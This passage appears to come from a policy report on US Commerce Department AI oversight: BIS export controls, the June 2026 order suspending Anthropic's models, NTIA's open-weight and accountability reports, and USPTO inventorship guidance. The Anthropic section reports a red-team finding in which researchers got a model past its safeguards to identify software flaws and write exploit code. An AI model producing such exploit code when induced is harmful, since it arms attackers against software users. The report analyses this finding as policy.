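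Biden's order called for the results of red-teaming based on NIST's guidance, so NIST would have set out how to test and BIS would have collected the results. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* reports that the department had already received initial responses from major developers and cloud companies to a similar mandatory survey.

BIS never finished the rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, and with it the instruction behind the proposal. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order the same reports as long as Congress keeps the act in force. Trump's order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, asks but does not require developers to let the government examine their models before release.

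### The control on closed model weights

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It also added entry 4E091 to the export control list to cover the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are those whose developers do not publish the weights.

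Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The export control entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the reporting proposal. A developer would have needed a license to put those weights on a server in many foreign countries. The control did not apply to customers who used the model over the internet, because the weights stayed on the developer's machines.

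BIS exempted all published weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. The rule therefore covered only the more capable closed models, which their owners already had strong commercial reasons to guard. That made sense while closed models were well ahead, since a thief or a foreign government had more to gain from them. If open-weight models caught up, more closed models would become exempt without any change to the rule.

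The control never took practical effect. Companies generally had until May 15, 2025, to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Two days earlier, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told his enforcement staff to ignore the rule, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS promised a formal repeal, but it didn't remove the entry on weights until the chip rule of November 2026.

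BIS did not enforce the rule from May 2025, but it left most of the text in its regulations for another 18 months. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) incorrectly wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office.

### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the government used export law to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refers to the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier AI model" but does not name the agency responsible.

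The Department of Commerce sent the letter under the export powers that BIS administers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is informed" letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. Some news reports name BIS as the sender. The difference has little legal importance, since BIS exercises the secretary's own authority, but Lutnick's signature shows that the decision came from the top of the department.

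Anthropic had released two models on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

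The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model anywhere in the world. It did not bar Americans, but Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Two weeks later Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of June 26 that let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. According to the German broadcaster DW, this followed commitments from Anthropic, including one to look for security problems proactively. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement.

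The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws the model had found minor and already known. The company later reported that all eight other models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was defending its product, but other researchers who had the Amazon report could check that claim, whereas Lutnick's letter gave no technical details.

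### Was using the model an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One in the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason.

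Commerce's case was strongest when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Some employees handle the model's weights, which Rozenshtein considers the part of a model that best fits export law.

Export controls are much harder to apply to ordinary customers, who send questions and receive answers without receiving the model's weights. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on BIS's website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

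The government might answer that a customer can extract a model's abilities through distillation. According to the Harvard essay, this is unconvincing because engineers can also work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer containing working attack code might itself be controlled technology. That could justify controlling dangerous answers. To justify blocking every foreign user, the government would also have to show that the safeguards could not reliably stop such answers, which was the point in dispute.

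The order's worldwide reach is another problem. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Chinese intelligence officer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce sends "is informed" letters fairly often about chip sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

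One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) and Mayer Brown reported. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which left the court with less reason to decide whether they had been lawful.

### What the institute supplies to BIS

In its June 2025 statement, the Commerce Department promised cooperation with BIS but did not say what the institute would provide, how often, or whether BIS had to consider it.

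The best evidence of actual cooperation is Kessler's testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026. When members asked whether BIS had analyzed Anthropic's models itself, Kessler replied that this job belonged elsewhere in the department and named the institute, S&P Global reported. BIS therefore seems to depend on the institute for technical judgments about models, which is sensible because BIS's expertise is in licensing and investigations.

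Kessler told the committee only that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He did not say that a test by the institute had led to it. A month earlier, four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked which officials or contractors prepared the technical evaluations, in a letter to Lutnick from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Kessler's testimony did not settle that question.

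The institute was involved by the time the controls ended. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the institute's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of the institute's view, so it calls for some caution. If the summary is fair, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had been the reason for the order. In that case, either the institute formed its opinion only after June 12, or Lutnick acted without that opinion or against it.

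There is less evidence of cooperation on chips. The institute's reports on Chinese models, such as its 2025 study of DeepSeek, could help BIS judge how well the chip controls are working, but BIS could use any published report that way. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, so BIS may not have been the office that needed the institute's advice.

The Anthropic order also changed what the institute's voluntary agreements mean in practice. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the president's June order. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer released its new models to only a small group of partners at the government's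 request.

This gives developers a strong reason to let the government test their models early, but it could also make them less frank with the institute. A company that shares an embarrassing result in confidence might find the Commerce Department using it to justify an export order. Kessler testified that the order already issued had gone through no interagency review and needed none, although three other departments normally review license applications.

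### An open-weight model that tests badly

If an American company published the weights of a new model, and the institute then found that the model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, BIS could do very little. Section 734.7 of the export regulations excludes most published technology and software, and weights that anyone can download without restriction almost certainly count as published. A license requirement would also come too late, because people around the world would already have copies.

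BIS would be in a better position before publication, while the weights are still private. It could send the developer an "is informed" letter requiring a license before the weights left the country or reached a foreign national, both of which would happen if they were posted online. This would be a new use of the power, and a court might reject it, but it avoids the biggest weakness of the Anthropic order because the developer would be handing over the weights. BIS would have difficulty finding out in time, since the developer can refuse to let the institute test the model first.

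BIS could also narrow the exclusion for published technology, as it has done for guns. Since 2020, the export rules have applied to computer files that let a machine make the main part of a firearm, even when someone posts them online. A similar exception for dangerous model weights would probably bring a lawsuit. The Harvard essay notes that the exclusion protects the free exchange of information, and the Constitution limits how far the government can restrict that exchange.

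None of this would work on a Chinese model, because a company that publishes weights from China is not exporting anything from the United States. BIS can instead try to keep chips from the company. It put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, which may have slowed the company down, but seventeen months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model of its time.

Open-weight models also limit what an order like the one to Anthropic can achieve, because blocking foreigners from a closed model protects little if they can get the same help elsewhere. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same abilities as Fable 5. Anthropic said they did for the narrow technique in the Amazon report, since Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws. The argument is weaker for Mythos 5, because the best Chinese models still trailed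 the strongest American ones at writing exploits.

Once an open-weight model is on the internet, the institute can warn people about it, but BIS can do almost nothing. The government would need a new rule or law to keep such models from being published, and in 2024 NTIA advised the president not to restrict open weights for the time being.

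## Policy advice: the National Telecommunications and Information Administration

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) could advise President Biden not to restrict open-weight models, but it could not restrict them itself. It also speaks for the administration, for example when its head, Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth, testifies to Congress. NTIA does not test AI models or write technical standards, so it must rely on others when its advice depends on what a model can do.

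An NTIA study usually starts with a request for comment, a public notice with a list of questions that anyone may answer. Staff read the answers, meet interested groups and write a report. NTIA produced its two main AI reports, both from 2024, in this way.

NTIA also runs a broadband grant program worth more than $42 billion, which President Trump has since tried to use against state AI laws.

### The accountability report

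In April 2023 NTIA asked the public 34 questions about how to hold companies responsible for the AI systems they build and use. It received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 from individuals and 175 from organizations. Nearly half of the organizations were companies or trade associations.

*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) described accountability as a chain of information about a system, independent evaluation of it, and consequences for whoever is responsible. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would first have to disclose what data it used and where the software performs badly. An outside auditor could then test the software, and a regulator, court or customer could act on the results. Disclosure achieves little unless someone checks the information and someone acts on the findings.

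Goodman distinguished two kinds of evaluation. In the first, an auditor checks whether software does what its seller claims. This usually gives a clear answer and lets consumer protection agencies act against false claims. In the second, an auditor applies criteria independent of those claims, such as whether the software unlawfully discriminates. This is harder because the auditor needs an agreed method and has to know what the law counts as discrimination.

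NTIA made eight recommendations. Three called for guidance, on audits, on disclosure, and on how existing liability law applies to AI. Two called for the government to support evaluation with staff, computing power, data and research. The last three were closer to regulation:

- agencies should require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed, using existing or new legal powers;
- the government should build capacity to deal with AI risks that cut across industries, for example by keeping registers of high-risk systems and of incidents;
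- federal contractors and grant recipients should have to manage their AI systems soundly.

Goodman called the creation of the institute an important step toward the research NTIA wanted. NTIA could recommend audits but could not specify how an auditor should test a language model, which was for the institute and the rest of NIST to work out.

The main objection was that audits would cost more than they were worth. ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) quotes Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, who wanted businesses to hire more AI engineers, not "more auditors and lawyers". Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a labor group, had argued the opposite in its comment to NTIA, saying that companies that certify themselves generally show only that they followed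 guidelines they or their industry wrote.

Goodman acknowledged a different problem, which commenters called "audit-washing". A company can use a weak audit to make a bad product look safe, and weak audits are likely while the standards for testing AI are immature. This is a reason to improve measurement, and to wait to make audits compulsory until auditors know how to do them well.

Congress has not required AI developers to undergo such audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits of advanced AI developers from 2028, and that California and New York require safety disclosures and incident reports. These laws resemble NTIA's recommendations, but that does not show that legislators drew on them.

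### Why open weights are a separate problem

In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden asked for a second report, on powerful open-weight models. NTIA received 332 comments and published its findings in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

Users can retrain a published model for their own purposes at a small fraction of the cost of building one, and can remove its safeguards in the same way. They can also run it on their own machines, which allows a hospital to keep patient records private but also prevents the developer from seeing when a criminal uses the model.

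NTIA considered three policies: restricting the release of model weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or actively promoting openness. It chose monitoring, mainly because of how it defined the relevant risk.

### Marginal risk

NTIA considered only marginal risk, the added danger that the institute also emphasizes in its guideline on misuse. Under NTIA's definition, a risk had to meet three conditions.

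1. Open weights must make the risk greater than it would be if the developer kept the same kind of model closed.
2. The risk must be greater than that from other technology, such as search engines or small AI models.
3. Future open models must add to the risk from those that people can already download.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that can explain how to make a toxin. The danger does not come from the open weights if a closed model gives the same explanation just as readily, or from advanced AI if a quick web search finds it. Blocking the new model changes little if people have already downloaded one that explains it equally well. NTIA applied this last test mainly to proposals to restrict weights, since only those depend on stopping a release.

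The evidence available in July 2024 did not show a marginal risk large enough to justify restrictions. NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information on the internet did. Besides knowledge, an attacker would need materials, equipment and practical skill. NTIA thought the clearest near-term danger from cyberattacks might be better phishing emails, but attackers already had many free tools, and defenders could use open models too.

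NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine either that restrictions on open models were justified or that they never would be. Researchers had mostly studied models that were already public, and those results were of little use for predicting what the next model might do. Nobody knew how much easier it would be to misuse a future open model than to jailbreak a future closed one.

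NTIA argued that banning the release of model weights until the government knows more about the risk would do serious and fairly certain harm. Outside researchers would lose access to models they use to study safety, small companies would lose inexpensive models to build on, and investment might move abroad. A ban would also cut off much of the evidence needed to judge the risk. It might not work, because developers in other countries could publish similar models, and some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights.

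### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

NTIA proposed a cycle of three steps. The first two depend heavily on measurements of the kind the institute makes.

| Step | What NTIA proposed | What the institute could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence | Test and audit advanced models, support research, and choose warning signs for each risk | Tests of closed and open models; studies of how much a model helps a person do a task |
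| Evaluate it | Compare the warning signs with thresholds; track how far open models lag behind closed ones | Scores for open and closed models on the same scale |
| Act | Restrict some models, or reduce the risk in another way, such as by controlling materials | Technical advice, but no legal power |

The first step uses closed models as an early warning. Open models had tended to match the abilities of the best closed ones within months or years, so a dangerous ability in a closed model suggests that open models will have it later. NTIA named the institute's planned tests of leading models as a way to spot such abilities early. It also wanted the government to publish the results of tests on open models before release, as far as possible.

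NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. The government would have to decide on any restriction within that period, because it could not recall the open model's weights once they were released.

An appendix illustrates how the cycle could work for weapons. One scale records who could make a weapon with a model's help, from someone with a specialized doctorate to an average adult. The other records how easily that person could get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local store. If only people with doctorates could make the weapon with the model's help, and they had to buy the materials from a lightly regulated supplier, the government would do nothing. If people with a master's degree could make it, and the supplier faced no legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting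 either the models or the materials.

The institute could help fill in the first scale through uplift trials, the subject of its November 2026 draft, but not the second, which requires knowledge of the market for dangerous materials. NTIA offered the appendix as an illustration and did not propose actual thresholds.

### Would the warning come in time?

Supporters of open models liked the report. In *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), the Open Technology Institute welcomed the report's attention to the benefits of open models for safety, competition and research.

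A serious weakness of the argument, which NTIA itself recognized, is that a model may be proved dangerous only after its developer has released it. The reply is that tests of closed models provide advance warning. That works only if open models lag behind closed ones by long enough for officials to act, and if the open model's developer is within those officials' jurisdiction.

By 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models trailed American ones by roughly four to eight months in the institute's tests, though the lag could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill. An agency would struggle to write a rule in eight months, and no American rule on publishing model weights would bind the Chinese companies.

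NTIA's 2024 finding on cyber risk is out of date because the institute's tests showed that the open-weight model Kimi K3 could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company network. NTIA's method still works, but officials using it would now have to ask how much Kimi K3 adds to what attackers can already do with closed models and hacking tools.

The third test raises another problem. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, no single release adds much risk, but ten together may add a great deal. NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another, but it did not explain how officials should limit the total risk. Without a limit, the test favors allowing the next release.

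NTIA also advised against relying on size to decide which models to monitor. Biden's order defined powerful models partly as those with at least tens of billions of parameters. But Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, and some tools for designing biological molecules were even smaller.

NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks and respond to them. Much of its advice was about building that capacity, but Congress seems not to have taken that part very seriously, given the institute's small budget.

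### What became of the advice

Neither Biden nor Trump banned publishing model weights. The Biden administration's short-lived export control on model weights exempted published ones. Trump revoked the order that led to NTIA's report, but his AI Action Plan encouraged openness more strongly than NTIA had.

The government has done less to follow NTIA's advice on monitoring. The institute compares open and closed models, which comes close to measuring how long open models take to catch up, but it has not tied its public findings to thresholds or planned government responses. The nearest equivalent is the classified threshold for cyber capabilities under Trump's June 2026 order on advanced models. Outsiders cannot check that threshold, and the institute's agreements keep most results on unreleased models confidential, so the public sees little of the evidence NTIA wanted officials to collect.

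The Action Plan gave NTIA the smaller job of bringing interested groups together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. A ten-person law firm, for instance, could run an open model on its own computer to search clients' files without sending them to an AI company. The plan sets no deadline for this work.

Such a firm would need to know which open model to choose, and NTIA cannot tell it. The institute's reports could help, especially on how easily an attacker can hijack a model. They also show that some of the best open models are Chinese, which is a difficulty for the administration because Lutnick has called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Unless good American alternatives are available, a campaign for open models could lead more small businesses to use Chinese ones.

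### The secretary's list of state laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. It gave the Commerce Department two tasks, one for the secretary and one for NTIA, neither of which involves testing a model.

The secretary had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. JD Supra's *March 2026* says the secretary may refer laws on the list to a Justice Department task force, which can challenge them in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States*, the list must include at least the laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs" and those that may force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution.

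The second category is awkward for the department because in 2024 NTIA urged agencies to improve disclosure about AI systems and, in some cases, to require it. The two positions are compatible, since the order covers only disclosures that may be unconstitutional, but a state could fairly cite the department's own report to defend its law.

The order named only one law, Colorado's act against algorithmic discrimination. Others soon suggested more. S&P Global reported that Representatives Evans and Langworthy singled out New York's law on advanced AI in a letter, arguing that it made the state a "de facto national regulator".

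It is unclear whether Lutnick ever published the list. Lawyers were still waiting for it in March. In May NTIA had yet to define an "onerous" law, which suggests that the department had not published a list of them by then. As of mid-June, the White House had given no sign of suing a state over its AI law or withholding money, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

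### Broadband money as a lever

NTIA was to attach a condition to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to bring internet service to places without it. Many states' building plans cost less than Congress had provided, leaving about $21 billion unspent. Roth credits the savings to the administration's decision to favor the cheapest technology over fiber. States hope to spend the rest on "non-deployment" uses, such as teaching digital skills or helping people afford a connection.

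The order required the department to issue a notice, through NTIA, making states with onerous AI laws ineligible for the non-deployment money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Those states would keep their construction grants.

According to Lawfare, the administration relies on parts of the 2021 law that let NTIA judge whether a state's spending plan is in the public interest. The implied argument is that a state's AI laws bear on that judgment. In a March 10 letter, the House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) replied that Congress had deliberately given states flexibility over the money and that NTIA could not limit how they used it. The Supreme Court also requires conditions on federal grants to be clear and related to the program's purpose. The states would have a good case, because a rule about hiring software has little to do with laying cable.

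The threat had some effect before NTIA had written any rule. *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (longform.social, 2026) reported in May that the state's AI bills had stopped advancing. The threat had less effect elsewhere. Illinois legislators passed their audit requirement almost unanimously, and ABC News reported that states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

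NTIA kept postponing the notice. Its chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, said in February that the agency was trying to narrow the definition of an onerous law. In June, Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) quoted Roth as promising guidance on the leftover money "this summer".

On September 3, NTIA announced a new round of construction grants for places that earlier rounds had missed and left other uses to later guidance, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). The condition on AI laws covers only non-deployment money, so every dollar spent on these grants reduces the sum that NTIA could withhold. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that senators of both parties were still asking for the guidance at the end of September. NTIA had therefore threatened to withhold money over AI laws but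 had not yet made a working rule for doing so.

NTIA's dispute with California in November 2026, which is easy to confuse with this one, concerned telecommunications law, not AI. Neenan (2026) reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that the state took its broadband money but still wanted to enforce its own rules on net neutrality and on companies' duty to provide basic service. NTIA held to its conditions.

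NIST also approves some state BEAD proposals after NTIA does. This is grant administration and is unrelated to the institute.

Congress could make both of the department's tasks largely unnecessary by overriding state AI laws itself. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would make rules on testing and auditing models uniform nationwide but leave states free to regulate discrimination and harms to children. In November one of its Democratic cosponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed changes that would preserve stronger state laws. Broadband Breakfast expects the dispute to carry over to the new Congress, which convenes on January 3, 2027.

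## Patents: the Patent and Trademark Office

Like NTIA, the USPTO advises the president, but its main job is to decide which inventions qualify for a patent. It is part of the Commerce Department's AI work because researchers now use AI models to find drugs, design chips and develop materials. A patent usually lasts 20 years from the application date. If a company could not patent a drug it had found with the help of a model, it would have less reason to pay for clinical trials.

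The Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes the USPTO's role as encouraging and protecting innovation in AI and other new technologies. USPTO examiners decide from a written description whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious. The office does not test models for safety, so a patent on a training method is not evidence that the resulting models are safe.

The USPTO also decides which AI techniques are eligible for patents. Its director, John Squires, described one such decision to a House subcommittee in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2026). The case, *Ex parte Desjardins*, concerned a way of training a model to learn new skills without losing old ones. Squires treated the method as a concrete improvement in how computers work rather than an abstract idea, which nobody can patent. But the USPTO's AI policy has changed most on who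 counts as the inventor when a model helped with the invention.

### Thaler v. Vidal

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for patents on two inventions and named an AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. The USPTO rejected the applications in April 2020, and a federal district court upheld its decision the next year. Thaler then appealed to the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country.

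In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that only a human being can be an inventor. The patent statute defines an inventor as an "individual", which in federal law ordinarily means a human being, and the court found no sign that Congress meant anything else. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

Thaler named no human inventor, so the judges did not have to decide whether someone who invents with an AI system's help can get a patent, a question the USPTO has answered twice.

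### The 2024 and 2025 guidance

President Biden's executive order on AI gave the USPTO 120 days to issue guidance. The result was the USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), published that February. It used a test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about which of several people had invented something. To count as an inventor under that test, a person must:

- contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or to making it work;
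- make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality compared with the whole invention;
- do more than explain well-known ideas to the real inventors.

Courts use this test to decide which members of a team are inventors. The USPTO extended it to a person working alone with an AI system. That person had to contribute significantly to every claim in the patent. Claims are the numbered statements that define what the patent's owner can stop others from doing. If no human had contributed enough, nobody could patent the invention. The USPTO wanted to avoid "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity".

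Squires withdrew that guidance in November 2025. In the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), he limited the *Pannu* test to inventions involving more than one human. He reasoned that an AI system is not a person and cannot be a joint inventor, so joint inventorship is not at issue when one human works with a model.

A person working alone must instead meet the ordinary test of conception, which requires a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" in the inventor's mind. A general goal or research plan is not enough. The inventor must know every feature of the claimed invention so clearly that someone with ordinary skill could make it without extensive research.

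The 2025 guidance compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. Under the guidance, AI systems may generate ideas but remain tools of the person who conceived the invention. Squires also kept the rule from Thaler's case and applied it to foreign filings, so an applicant cannot claim the earlier filing date of a foreign application that names an AI tool as its only inventor.

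The law did not change between the two texts. Patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) noted that both texts rest on older Federal Circuit decisions and attributed the difference to the change of administration. In their view, Squires wanted examiners to read the same cases more flexibly and grant more patents. Neither text binds the courts, because such guidance does not have the force of law.

### A chemist and a molecule

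Suppose a chemist working alone asks an AI model for a drug molecule that blocks a protein tumors need to grow, and the model proposes one. The USPTO used a similar case, a compound for treating cancer, as one of its two worked examples in 2024, according to WilmerHale (2024).

Whether she is the inventor depends on what else she did. The table shows how the two tests would probably apply.

| What the chemist did | February 2024 test | November 2025 test |
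|---|---|---|
| Asked for a molecule that blocks the protein and copied the answer | Probably not the inventor | Unclear |
| Wrote a detailed prompt that led the model to a particular solution | Possibly the inventor | Depends on how much of the molecule she already had in mind |
| Changed the proposed molecule so that it would survive stomach acid | Probably the inventor of the new version | Probably the inventor of the new version |
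| Made the proposed molecule and found by experiment that it worked | Possibly the inventor | Possibly the inventor, under older case law |

The first case is the hardest. Under the 2024 test, giving a model a problem was not enough to make someone an inventor, and neither was recognizing a good answer, especially if other chemists could easily see its value. Under the 2025 test, the chemist had only a goal before she asked the model, but after reading its answer she knows the exact structure and could describe it in full.

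When a model produces a finished molecule for the chemist, it is possible that no human conceived it, in which case nobody can patent it. One could argue that she is still the inventor. The USPTO cites an 1853 Supreme Court case in which the justices said it made no difference whether Samuel Morse got the information for his telegraph from books or from talking to experts. But Morse used what he learned to work out his own design. If an expert had given him a finished one, the expert would have been the inventor.

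The second case shows that the 2025 test is harder to meet in one respect. In 2024 a significant contribution was enough, and a skillful prompt could count as one. Read literally, the 2025 test requires a lone inventor to have conceived the whole invention, so a good prompt helps only if it shows that she already had the solution in mind.

The last case depends on how unpredictable chemistry is. A person does not become an inventor by making something that another person conceived. But courts have sometimes held that a chemical compound is not conceived until someone makes it, because until then nobody could reasonably expect it to work. The 2024 guidance allowed for this. The 2025 guidance does not discuss it, but the court decisions still stand.

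An engineer who had trained the model specifically to find molecules that block this protein might be a joint inventor. The *Pannu* test applies under both versions when two humans are involved. A company that only owns a general-purpose model has a much weaker claim, since the USPTO wrote in 2024 that owning or overseeing an AI system does not make anyone an inventor.

In practice the chemist has a better chance of getting a patent now. Examiners usually presume that an application names the right inventors, and in 2024 the USPTO told them to check the file carefully for evidence that it did not. The 2025 guidance drops that instruction. But if she later sues a competitor for copying the drug, the competitor can demand her prompts and laboratory notes and argue that she invented nothing. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, treats uncertainty about who invented what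 as a separate risk that buyers should consider when they value a patent.

This risk will probably grow as models do more of the inventive work. Before the 2024 guidance, the American Intellectual Property Law Association (AIPLA) told the USPTO that the core ideas still came from humans. An international federation of patent attorneys replied that AI was becoming able to make patentable contributions when a human had only given it a problem. *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that AI agents were producing inventions faster than patent offices could define who owns them, which fits the federation's view better than AIPLA's.

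### What the institute would ask

The institute's staff would test the chemistry skills of the model that proposed the drug, to find out whether it could also help someone make a poison. Their tests would not depend on who conceived the drug. The USPTO's examiners do not need access to the model, because they work from the application and the chemist's signed statement that she is the inventor.

Whether a drug can be patented and whether the model used to design it is dangerous are almost unrelated questions. A chemist who designed most of a drug herself and used a dangerous model only to check her work would have a good claim to a patent, but the institute would still have reason to worry about the model. If she instead got the finished design from a model that refused every dangerous request, she might be unable to patent the drug.

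The legal effects also differ. If the USPTO refuses the patent, the chemist and everyone else can still make the molecule. Even if it grants the patent, she needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration to sell the drug. Patent law is therefore a poor way to control dangerous chemistry.

The USPTO's one security power comes from a 1951 law, which requires it to keep a patent application secret if a defense agency decides that publishing it would harm national security. A secrecy order could keep the recipe for a new toxin out of the public record, but it would not stop the AI model that produced the recipe from giving it to other users.

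### Patents that a standard requires

The USPTO's work overlaps more with NIST's on technical standards. Some standards require the use of patented technology, and a patent covering that technology is called a standard-essential patent.

A company may hold a patent on one step of a method that a standards body adopts, such as a method for AI agents to prove their identity to one another. Before the body adopts the standard, the company cannot charge much for a license because the engineers could pick a different method. Once thousands of products use the standard, switching is expensive and the company can demand far more. Standards bodies therefore commonly ask participants to promise to license their patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

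Patent owners have the opposite complaint, that companies use their technology without a license because they expect a court, at worst, to make them pay what the license would have cost. Squires calls this "efficient infringement". He says a patent is "merely a suggestion" without injunctions, which are court orders to stop using the patented technology, and he wants courts to grant them more often.

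In December 2025 the USPTO set up a Standard-Essential Patent Working Group that reports to Squires. According to the USPTO (2025), the group will seek stronger remedies for patent owners, help smaller American organizations take part in standards work, and make licensing more predictable. The announcement names AI as one of the fields that depend on standards. It also describes the USPTO's work with the Justice Department on patent cases, but does not mention NIST.

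The group's first project is a pilot program called SPARK, which the USPTO (2026) announced in January. Small businesses, universities and nonprofits that contribute to standards will be able to earn certificates for faster examination of their patent applications. The certificates could be valuable, since applicants were waiting an average of 22.2 months for a first response in February 2026, according to Squires's testimony. SPARK could help NIST, which also wants more Americans on standards committees, but the announcement does not mention NIST either.

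Stronger remedies could also make NIST's work harder. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets wide adoption as a goal, and companies may hesitate to adopt a standard if a patent owner could get a court to stop their sales. But if patents are too weak, inventors may keep their best methods out of standards. The institute's guidelines on testing models raise this problem less often, because two laboratories can usually follow the same advice without using the same patented technology.

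### The 2023 joint inquiry

NIST and the USPTO have worked together on standard-essential patents before. In December 2019, they and the Justice Department issued a joint statement that courts should be able to grant injunctions to owners of these patents if the facts justified it, even if the owners had promised to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. All three agencies withdrew the statement in June 2022.

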